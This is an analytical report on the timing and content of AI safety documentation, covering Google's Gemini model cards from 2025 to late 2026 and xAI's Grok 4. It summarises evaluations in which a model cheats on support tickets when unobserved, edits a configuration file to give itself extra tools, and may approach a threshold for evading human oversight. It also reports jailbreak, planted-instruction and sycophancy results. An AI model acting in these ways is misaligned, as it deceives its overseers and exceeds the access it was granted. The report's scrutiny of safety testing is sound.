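| 28 April | 34 | A 17-page card with dangerous-capability results |
| 9 May | 45 | An update covering a second preview version, released on 6 May |
| 17 June | 84 | A technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family |
| 27 June | 94 | An update covering the generally available version |

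Google's model card of 16 April described tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave some results, so the documentation delay is 22 days. If the count starts at general availability in June, the card was about two months early.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists only one date for the model, "Updated 27 June 2025", which makes the delay look longer than three months.

### What the first card contained

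The April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long, and much of it covers performance. One long table compares the model's capability scores with those of five rival models. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.8 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The safety section is about two pages long. Google lists the kinds of test it ran, including red-teaming by specialist staff, automated red-teaming, and "assurance evaluations", which are tests by employees outside the team that built the model. It names the internal council that made the release decision. It admits that the model sometimes refuses harmless requests and can sound "preachy". But it gives no findings from the red-teaming, and for the assurance evaluations it reports only "low violation rates", without a figure.

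The only safety figures are five automated scores, each given as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. The table below shows them next to the scores Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, after revising the tests. An improvement is a negative number for violations and a positive number for the other two tests.

| Automated test | Change in the April card (percentage points) | Change for the same model in the May card |
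|---|---|---|
| Rule violations in text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Rule violations across several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Rule violations in answers about images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

These scores show how much the model changed from the older one, but not how often it still breaks the rules. Google describes the changes as "absolute" percentages, so the first row means that the share of test prompts on which the model broke Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points from Gemini 1.5 Pro. That could be a fall from 5 percent to 1.4 percent, or from 40 percent to 36.4 percent. A hospital would want to know which, but the card is consistent with both. A reader can work out only that the older model broke the rules on at least 3.6 percent of the prompts, since the new rate cannot be below zero. OpenAI's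 evaluations hub had many gaps, but it gave GPT-4.1's actual scores.

Knowing the starting rate would be of limited help because the scores count every violation equally, and Google's rules cover things as different as child sexual abuse material, harassment and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The total could fall while the worst kind of violation became more common. Google also compared Gemini 2.5's safety with that of a model older than its immediate predecessor, Gemini 2.0, so a customer moving from 2.0 to 2.5 could not tell from the card whether the new model was safer.

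The May column shows how much the scores depend on the test. Google wrote that it had computed the May scores with "new and improved evaluations" and that they were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The model had not changed, but the improvement on images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 and the improvement on text nearly doubled.

The card got a poor reception. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said it was impossible to verify Google's public commitments from so little information, published weeks after the launch. Thomas Woodside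 of the Secure AI Project noted that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

Wildeford and Woodside also complained that the card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. However, a copy that a third party saved on 19 April lists "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among the types of test and links to the framework. Either the critics overlooked this line or Google added it within three days.

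The evidence slightly favours an oversight. The saved copy has the original date and no note of a revision, whereas Google put a new date on the card when updating it in May. But Kahn and Nolan described a six-page card on 17 April, and the saved copy has seven pages. They may not have counted the seventh, which holds only the end of a sentence and a list of six safeguards. Comparing the saved copy with the Internet Archive's capture of 17 April would settle the question. The critics' larger complaint stands in either case, because the line gives no results.

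### The dangerous-capability results

Google promised in the April card that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", and twelve days later it added the results to the card itself. The 9 May version, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), contains these results with a few corrections.

Google's framework defines *critical capability levels*, points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold below each level as an early warning. The card covers seven critical levels in four areas, and Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of them.

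Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to a critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches one such level if it cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less of what they would cost with the AI tools of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for this level. Google wrote that revisions "in the next few months" might reach the level itself, and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards and would test more often.

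Google tested the model on two sets of hacking exercises. In the older set, the model had to break into a simulated server and find hidden information. It solved 75 of 76 exercises at college level, 10 of 13 at graduate level and 1 of 13 at the level of an experienced professional. The newer set covers more of what a real attack involves, such as researching the target, building tools and avoiding detection. The model solved 6 of 8 easy exercises in this set, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google considered the hard exercises the ones that resemble real attacks. Because the model failed most of them, Google concluded that it still lacked some of the skills an attacker needs.

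For biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google relied mostly on experts who read the model's answers to open-ended questions. They found the answers more detailed and accurate than those of earlier Gemini models, and some were "potentially actionable". The model also scored higher than its predecessors on three outside sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Google judged that the model might make several stages of an attack easier for someone with few resources, but did not reliably get them through the hardest ones. Anyone who asked the right questions could also get much of the information from Gemini 2.0. Google's own experts did not assess open-ended questions about chemical weapons. Outside testers covered chemistry, but Google left their results out.

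The card also covers AI research, because a model that can do it well could speed up the development of more dangerous models. Google ran five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73 on a scale where a good human solution scores 1, and its best attempts sometimes beat the human solution. Elsewhere in the card, Google puts the model's average at "roughly 10-30%" of expert performance. Google had recalculated the average for the May update and seems to have left the older sentence in place.

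In the last area, deception, Google tested whether the model could work out how its own surroundings operate and get around its overseers. In one test, the model handled customer-support tickets and could close more of them by cheating, provided an overseer did not notice. It passed two of five stealth tests and two of eleven situational-awareness tests. On eight of the eleven, it never succeeded in 50 attempts. Its best situational-awareness result was 46 percent, on a test that required it to change a configuration file to give itself access to extra tools.

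This is consistent with the April scores, since a model can break content rules less often than its predecessor and still be much better at hacking. But readers of the April card saw only the improvement in following content rules, and for the first 34 days after launch no user knew that the model had reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity.

Google tested the next version more lightly. It released this second preview on 6 May, "a couple of weeks early", so that developers could have it sooner (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*), and published the updated model card three days later. Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests, and the new version did about as well as the old one, solving 5 of 8 easy exercises, 13 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google also checked the new version's behaviour on child safety. For biology, AI research and deception, it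 reasoned that because the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds, a slightly newer version was unlikely to reach a critical level.

This is defensible if the two versions are as similar as their benchmark scores suggest. It also means that most of the dangerous-capability results in the 9 May card are for a model that Google had already replaced.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole model family, including the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ends with a discussion of safety evaluations. Google claims in the introduction that the 2.5 models are "substantially better at providing safe responses" without lecturing users or interfering with legitimate requests. Google (2025) last updated the model card on 27 June, when it added the generally available version and referred readers to the report for details.

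### Google's explanations

A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google's representatives had given three reasons for the documents' timing: that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model, and that it publishes a full report once per model family.

The April card documented the same model that Google had released as "experimental" in March, so the label was not a good reason to wait. Google ran the card's benchmarks on the 25 March version, whose identifier, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, appears in the card, and dated the results to March. In the May card, it added a footnote explaining that the model it had previously called "Preview" would now appear as "Experimental (03-25)".

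Google probably also had the five safety scores by launch day, since it wrote that they came from evaluations "conducted during the training and development phase". It could have published a card with the same tables on 25 March.

The label also did little to keep people from using the model. Google advertised it as better than competitors' products "by meaningful margins", and ordinary users could try it without an invitation or a subscription, though Google limited what they could do with it. By mid-April, Google was making the model widely available to college students in the United States, still under the name "Preview".

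Google's caution about documenting an unfinished model had some merit, because the model did change. The version of 6 May scored 75.6 percent on a coding test, up from 70.4, and 83.0 percent on competition mathematics, down from 86.7. A model card from March would have been slightly out of date by then. Google handled this by publishing both versions' results side by side three days after the new version came out, and there is no sign that this was difficult.

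Google published the model card before Gemini 2.5 Pro was finished, while it was still a preview, so it seems to have required cards for previews but not for experimental releases. A company can make that distinction, but here "experimental" and "preview" referred to the same model. In March, the public could not have known how long the exemption would last.

Google's assurance that it had tested the model beforehand is harder to assess. The statement of 2 April mentions "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", the routine tests behind the first card's scores and its remark about low violation rates, but not the dangerous-capability tests. Bankston thought there were two possibilities. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all Google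 users had the model. The second can't be quite right, because Google published the results on 28 April, well before general availability.

The expanded card suggests something in between. Google wrote that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that the 2.5 models would probably stay below the critical levels. When a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it builds before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. By this logic, Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the Gemini 2.0 tests and test the new model for dangerous capabilities later.

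Google did not say when it ran those tests, so it is uncertain whether this is what happened. In the April card, Google wrote that its evaluations, including the framework's, took place "prior to release". That counts against the idea, unless Google meant the release of the preview and not the experimental version. The May card omits "prior to release" from the same sentence. The change may be innocent editing, but it leaves readers without a clear statement that Google tested this model for dangerous capabilities before the public got it.

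The assumption behind the method held in this case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below every critical level in Google's tests. The margin was smallest in cybersecurity, where the model passed the alert threshold. Google could then no longer rely on those results to clear the next model, so it repeated the cybersecurity tests in May.

If Google had finished all its testing by 25 March, the delay is harder to excuse, because only the writing was left. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, the same day Google published its first card, and Kahn and Nolan reported the next day that OpenAI had published a safety report for o3.

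Google was more careful with Deep Think, a mode announced in May in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it was taking extra time to "conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and get further advice from safety experts, an approach it could also have taken in March.

Publishing one full report per model family avoids repetition, because related models share much of their design and training data. But this policy does not explain why the model card was late, since Google never presented the technical report as a substitute for the card. Nor does it explain the wait for the dangerous-capability results, which Google promised in the April card to publish separately, "at regular cadences", and released seven weeks before the technical report.

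The policy's main drawback is that the fullest account, the technical report dated 17 June, came last, after people had been using the model for twelve weeks. Bankston also worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions of its models, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as Evans's experiments with GPT-4.1 showed that same month. Google's light testing of the 6 May version is a mild example of what Bankston feared, though Google did disclose which tests it had skipped.

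### The lawmakers' letter

The dispute resumed in the summer, when PauseAI called a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people. On 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 UK lawmakers, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The list has since grown to 63 and includes members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

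PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. It rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a frontier system that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". This amounts to counting a delay from first public use, and the facts here support that, since the experimental version and the first preview were the same model.

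The letter is less accurate about what Google published. It says the card appeared "a month later", but the gap was 22 days. It also calls the card "minimal" without mentioning the 17-page version, which had been public for four months.

Its claim about outside testers is better supported. At Seoul, Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. The first card mentions no outside testing. The expanded card refers to "third party external testers" but does not name them, and Google reported only its own results.

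PauseAI considers this an explicit violation of the pledge. The pledge sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it was free to answer later. But the words "if at all" mean that even "no government has tested this model" would have been an acceptable answer, and Google could have given it in April without revealing anything sensitive.

Google finally addressed the question in its reply to the letter. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson added that outside testers, including "U.K. AISI", check the safety of its models and had done so for Gemini 2.5. AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that Nolan and Kahn had asked about. Google also gave TIME the names of other outside testers, including Apollo Research, which had tested GPT-4o for scheming,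 and a company called Dreadnode.

However, the institute had not received the model before its public release in March. Its tests could have influenced later versions or Google's safeguards, but not the decision to release, so their timing matters as much as who ran them. The Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so releasing the model first was not a clear breach.

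The lawmakers had asked for those dates. They wanted Google to name the outside testers of every future model and say exactly when each had tested it. They also wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for its safety reports. In the statement Nolan quotes, Google gave neither a definition of deployment nor a timetable.

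## Google's other Gemini releases, before and after 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of several Gemini models that Google released without a model card in early 2025. Google offered Gemini 2.0 Flash as a finished product for 69 days before publishing a card, and it never published one for Gemini 2.0 Pro. In August 2025, it began publishing cards for its main new models on the day it released them to the public. It did the same for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google has been less consistent with its longer reports on dangerous capabilities. It published one each for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, but there is no sign of any for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out between them.

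### Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro

Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. It opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash to the public in December 2024, and the model became generally available on 5 February 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash*. TechCrunch reported on 3 April that the model still had no model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 15 April, about four months after the experimental release.

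*Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*, in Android Police, pointed out that 2.0 Flash no longer had an "experimental" label, so Google could not use that label to explain this delay as it did with 2.5 Pro. Google also planned to switch off the February version after exactly a year, so customers had no model card for almost a fifth of the time it was due to be available.

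Google then published the missing model cards within days of each other. Its list dates the card for the smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite to 10 April, and the cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro followed on 15 and 16 April. Press attention may have sped up their release, but a spokesperson had said on 2 April that model cards were coming, so Google may already have been writing them.

In the six-page card for 2.0 Flash, Google gives the safety scores only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a weakness shared by the first card for 2.5 Pro. Rule violations fell by 1 percentage point in text and rose by 1.5 points in answers about images. Google calls the increase a "small regression" and says that violation rates remained low overall, but doesn't give the rates. A business that moved an image-reading product from 1.5 Pro to 2.0 Flash in February could not have learned of the regression from Google's card until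 mid-April.

The Gemini 2.0 Flash card also lists tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework but gives no results from them. Google later relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0 to argue that the 2.5 models would probably stay below its critical capability levels, but readers of the card could not check that argument.

In February 2025, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro, the larger model in the family, to developers and paying subscribers, again with the "experimental" label. A version of Google DeepMind's model card list from November 2026 or later has no card for it, only a footnote: "Gemini 2.0 Pro was released as an experimental model only."

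According to the footnote, the experimental label is a sufficient reason for having no card. In April 2025, Google was promising cards for models once they were past the experimental stage. Gemini 2.0 Pro never left that stage, because Google released 2.5 Pro in March and had little reason to finish the older model. Its card was therefore never due under Google's rule.

The rule works badly when models change quickly. A developer could release its best model as an experiment, let millions of people use it for two months, and then replace it with another experiment. It could repeat this for years without having to publish a safety document, so developers that improve their models faster would have to publish less.

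Gemini 2.0 Pro still has no safety document. The closest is a remark in the 2.0 Flash card that the 2.0 family broke content rules less often than 1.5 Pro "in most modalities", which does not describe any test of 2.0 Pro in particular. Google's position has some merit, because few businesses build on a model they expect to disappear, and a card for a withdrawn model is of no use to someone choosing what to buy. But this only justifies skipping the card after the model has gone. People were using 2.0 Pro before then, and outside researchers might still want to know how it compared with 2.5 Pro.

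### Launch dates and card dates after 2.5 Pro

As with 2.5 Pro, Google's list gives only the date each card was last updated. For example, the list dates the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite card 26 September 2025, but a copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July. A card was therefore on time if its listed date matches the model's launch date, but a later listed date does not show that the card was late.

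| Model | First public access | First card | Documentation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 April 2025 (preview) | By 26 June 2025 | At most 70 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | By 1 August 2025 | 0 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | By 18 November 2025 | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 (preview) | By 19 February 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | By 19 May 2026 | 0 days |
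| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | By 2 September 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | 0 days |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only uncertain case. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Apr 2025)* dates the preview to 17 April 2025, the day after Google published its first model card for 2.5 Pro. A copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 June, 70 days after the preview and three months before the date on the list. Google labelled that copy "updated", so there was probably an earlier version, and the true delay may be much shorter.

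The first clear change came with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, when Google published the model card with the first release. Google had promised in May to run extra safety tests on this slower mode. According to Particle's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to AI Ultra Subscribers*, the first users were subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan, who got a small daily allowance of prompts. OpenAI had released deep research in much the same way six months earlier, but without a system card.

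Google also had a model card ready before it released Gemini 3 Pro, if an anonymous user's note is right. The user posted a copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) at 13:16 Central European Time on 18 November, and noted that Google had put the card online and taken it down again and that the release was still a few hours away. The copy also supports the date on Google's list, whereas for most other models in the table the listed date is the only evidence.

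Google wrote in that card that the document included more essential information than earlier cards. In its launch announcement, quoted by Fortune (2025), Google claimed "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date" and better resistance to prompt injection. A card was available the same day, so readers could compare these claims with it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence that Google had changed its practice. Google released it in preview on 19 February 2026 (TechInformed, 2026), and Google Cloud labelled it a "public preview". In April 2025, a preview model could go weeks without a model card, but 3.1 Pro had one on the day of its release. Google also had cards ready for less prominent models. It offered 3.5 Flash to subscribers at its I/O conference in May (Google, 2026), and the model's card is dated the first day of the conference.

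California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, may have contributed to Google publishing its model cards on time, because it makes a late card for a large model risky. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Google published the cards for 2.5 Deep Think and 3 Pro on time before the law took effect. Criticism of the 2.5 Pro release is another plausible cause.

### Argon and other restricted releases

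The gap for Argon is zero days if its release is counted from 13 October 2026, when developers and subscribers got the model and the date on its card. Google had announced the model on 30 September but limited it to trusted cybersecurity partners because it was so capable at cybersecurity, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. These partners belonged to the Fairwind Program, which Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes as made up of governments and trusted partners.

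Google chose the first users, so the restricted launch was not a public release, and the documentation delay counted from public release is zero. The delay is at most 13 days if counted from the restricted launch. It could be shorter, because an earlier version of the card may have been published before the listed date.

Google limited the first release of Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders, which is easier to justify than OpenAI's limited release of deep research, which anyone with $200 could join. Google also had a reason to wait before describing Argon's safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, it was using the early group's feedback to refine them and giving the US government access to the model under a voluntary scheme.

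This is a weaker reason for withholding the capability results. The same article reports that the defenders received Argon without its cyber guardrails, so they would have benefited most from a published account of what the model could do in that state, though Google may have told them privately.

Google announced three models on 21 July 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is launching three new AI models*). Two of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, have model cards on Google's list with that date. The third, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, is not on the list. Google adapted it from 3.5 Flash to find and fix security flaws, and offered it only to governments and trusted partners.

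Kevin Bankston had feared something close to this in April 2025 for specialised versions of Google's models. The restriction reduces the danger from misuse, and detailed results could help attackers. But it also means that the public knows least about the models Google has trained most specifically for hacking-related work.

Google repeated the Argon approach two weeks later with Gemini 4 Carbon. It gave a few cyber defence companies access on 28 October, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*, and paying subscribers and developers access on 10 November, according to NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). A version of Google's list whose newest entry was dated 5 November had no card for Carbon. That version may predate the public release, so it does not show that Carbon's card was late.

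Google released Gemini 4 Neon directly to the public on 18 November, with a separate cyber version for vetted professionals, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). The model seems to have had a model card at or very near launch, since launch coverage from the news site Sada El-Balad, *ثورة في عالم البرمجة .. جوجل تكشف عن Gemini 4 Neon*, credited two coding scores to the official card. Mediasat also reported two of Google's own safety figures: the model acted outside its assigned task in 0.09 percent of cases and passed an honesty test 99.2 percent of the time.

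### Model cards and framework reports

Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that the full results of its evaluations are in separate framework reports and are "summarized in our model cards".

In July 2026 Gemini 3 Pro was the only model listed there under safety reports. By then Google had published four versions of the framework itself, most recently Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. In April 2025 Google had promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities. That promise does not appear in the opening of the 2.5 Flash card dated two months later, where Google refers readers to the technical report instead.

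Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month as the model. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google published only a summary for its next leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. The card reports that the model had reached several of the alert thresholds that 3 Pro had already reached, and had improved at AI research, but gives few details.

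Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, known limitations and safety policies. Its assessment of dangerous capabilities is based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached no critical capability level. Google judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities of this kind and was therefore unlikely to reach such a level either. For more detail, the card refers readers to the 3.1 Pro card, which is itself a summary.

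The inference is reasonable if 3.5 Flash is no more capable than 3.1 Pro in the areas that matter. Google was least willing to rely on this inference in cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. It ran additional tests in that area and concluded that 3.5 Flash remained below the critical level.

Google did not publish the scores for 3.5 Flash, although it had for 2.5 Pro. The 3.5 Flash card was on time but gave less information on this point than the 2.5 Pro card, which came out 34 days after that model's launch.

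There is no sign that Google later published a framework report for the 3.5 models. It might have intended one for Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model planned for June 2026. Google announced in September that it would not release that model, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

Gemini 3 Deep Think has a similar gap. Google announced it in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* as a mode that pushed the model's performance further, and gave it to safety testers before subscribers. Its predecessor has an entry on Google's list of model cards, but Gemini 3 Deep Think does not, so any results for it would have to be in another model's document. That could be enough, since the mode runs on a Gemini 3 model, but readers who want to know whether longer reasoning makes the model more dangerous have no obvious place to look.

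Google resumed full reporting with Gemini 4 Argon. In his blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, and a long assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. Google wrote that it had expanded its reporting because frontier models were advancing quickly and their risks required "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

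The findings for Argon were more serious than those for 2.5 Pro. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching a lower-tier threshold for evading human oversight. Google said it had added safeguards in response.

Mowshowitz approved of the length but found the report frustrating to read. Google often gave scores without enough context to interpret them. It also compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

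## Grok 4: six weeks without a model card

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card 42 days later, on 20 August. It had released Grok 3 in February without a safety document, and there is no sign that it ever published one. OpenAI and Google had documented older models before they fell behind on documentation, but xAI had not published safety test results for any earlier version of Grok. In the six weeks before the Grok 4 model card appeared, safety researchers at two competitors doubted that xAI had tested the model. An adviser to xAI insisted that it had, and nobody outside the company could tell who was right.

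### Grok 3 and the draft framework

xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by the next one, in France. In February 2025 it released a draft, which xAI (2025) expected to apply "to future models not currently in development". Grok 3 came out the same month, so the draft did not cover it. xAI reissued the draft on 20 February with the same limit and the same promise of an updated version within three months.

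The draft framework may not have covered Grok 4 either. In *Grok 4 Various Things*, Mowshowitz (2025) guessed that the new model was essentially Grok 3 with much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. If xAI had already started that work in February, the draft framework excluded both models.

*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI had published no safety testing for earlier versions of Grok. The closest thing to a published finding about Grok 3 is a sentence in the Grok 4 model card, where xAI wrote that "previous generations of Grok" had been willing to help with serious crimes and easy to hijack with planted instructions. xAI gave no figures and did not name the generations, but Grok 3 was the most recent of them. Grok 3's users learned of these faults six months after its release.

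### The launch of Grok 4

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI presented Grok 4 the next day. Musk had said earlier that day that the chatbot had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix it, but he and his team did not mention the episode in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

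An earlier version of Grok had written the posts, so a model card for Grok 4 would not have explained them, but they gave customers a reason to ask what xAI had changed. Within days, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and replied with "MechaHitler", a meme from the episode. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI's fix, which Willison traced, was to edit the system prompt and publish the new wording. In a post around the launch, Willison (2025) argued that xAI had to do "a lot better than this" if it wanted developers to build on Grok, and added that the model did not even have a model card.

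xAI called Grok 4 "the world's smartest artificial intelligence". Its best evidence was a score of 15.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, nearly double that of the next model. Mowshowitz thought Grok 4 did better on tests than in ordinary use and still preferred OpenAI's o3-pro, but he put it in the same range as the leading models in the areas where it was strong. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1, that the model was not at the frontier, would therefore have been hard for xAI to make. The company did not try it, or any other. When Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would come out later, xAI did not reply.

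Anyone could subscribe to Grok for $30 a month, and developers could use the new model through the API. In mid-July xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and said that every federal agency could buy its products. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar deals. The department may have seen test results privately, but a hospital or a small software firm choosing between the four companies' models had no model card from xAI to consult.

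### The critics and xAI's adviser

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety "since I work at a competitor", but that "it's not about competition". In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai quotes him calling xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He pointed out that xAI had published no system card or information about tests for dangerous capabilities, and said it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. He also objected to Grok's new companion mode, in which the chatbot plays characters such as a jealous girlfriend, because he thought it would make users emotionally dependent.

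Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that OpenAI and Google, which had also published late, "have issues". But he wrote that they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and that xAI did not.

The distinction matters because a company that has tested a model can publish the missing results in a few weeks, while a company that skipped testing doesn't know what it has released and can't fix that by writing faster. Outsiders can't tell which is the case until the document appears. Google's assurance that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro was just as hard to check at first, but Google had published safety results for older models, so there was some reason to believe it.

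Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. As an adviser, he was better placed to know than Barak or Marks, but he also had a stake in the answer. He did not say which tests xAI had run, when, or how the model had scored, so readers could not judge how adequate the testing was. His statement would have been true even if xAI had run only one short biology test the day after launch. Marks could not prove that xAI had done no testing, because outsiders cannot see a company's unpublished tests.

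xAI had shown that it could let others check a claim when it wanted to. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, confirmed Grok 4's score and approved the slide that xAI showed at the launch, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam' as the AI Race Heats Up*. Nobody outside was in a position to do the same for its safety tests.

The only public evidence came from people trying the model. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, by an anonymous user, reported weak safeguards within two days of the launch and noted by 15 July that xAI had added simple filters.

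### What xAI tested

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long without its references. It covers two versions of the model, the web app for consumers and the API for businesses. Mowshowitz's comment in *AI #131 Part 2* was "Better late than never."

The only date on the card is "last updated" 20 August. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noted that xAI edited the card on 21 or 22 August without announcing the edit or changing the date. The first version was therefore online by then, so the delay was 42 days, or 44 at most.

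| Test | What the model had to do | API | Web app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer practical questions about laboratory work with viruses | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find the mistake in a biology protocol | 47% | 44% |
| WMDP, biology | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 87% | 88% |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same for chemistry | 83% | 85% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | The same for hacking | 79% | Not given |
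| CyBench | Solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises | 43% | Not given |
| MASK | Stay honest under pressure to lie | Lied on 43% | Not given |
| Harmful requests | Refuse | Answered 0% | Answered 0% |
| Harmful requests with a jailbreak | Refuse | Answered 0–1% | Answered 1% |
| AgentHarm | Refuse to carry out harmful tasks with software tools | Complied with 14% | Not given |
| AgentDojo | Ignore planted instructions | Hijacked in 2% | Not given |

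Biology was xAI's "area of highest concern". Grok 4 scored higher than human experts on both BioLP-Bench, where experts score 38.4 percent, and the virology test, where its score was about three times the experts' 22.1 percent. xAI ran these tests with the safeguards off, so the scores reflect what the model could offer someone who bypassed the safeguards.

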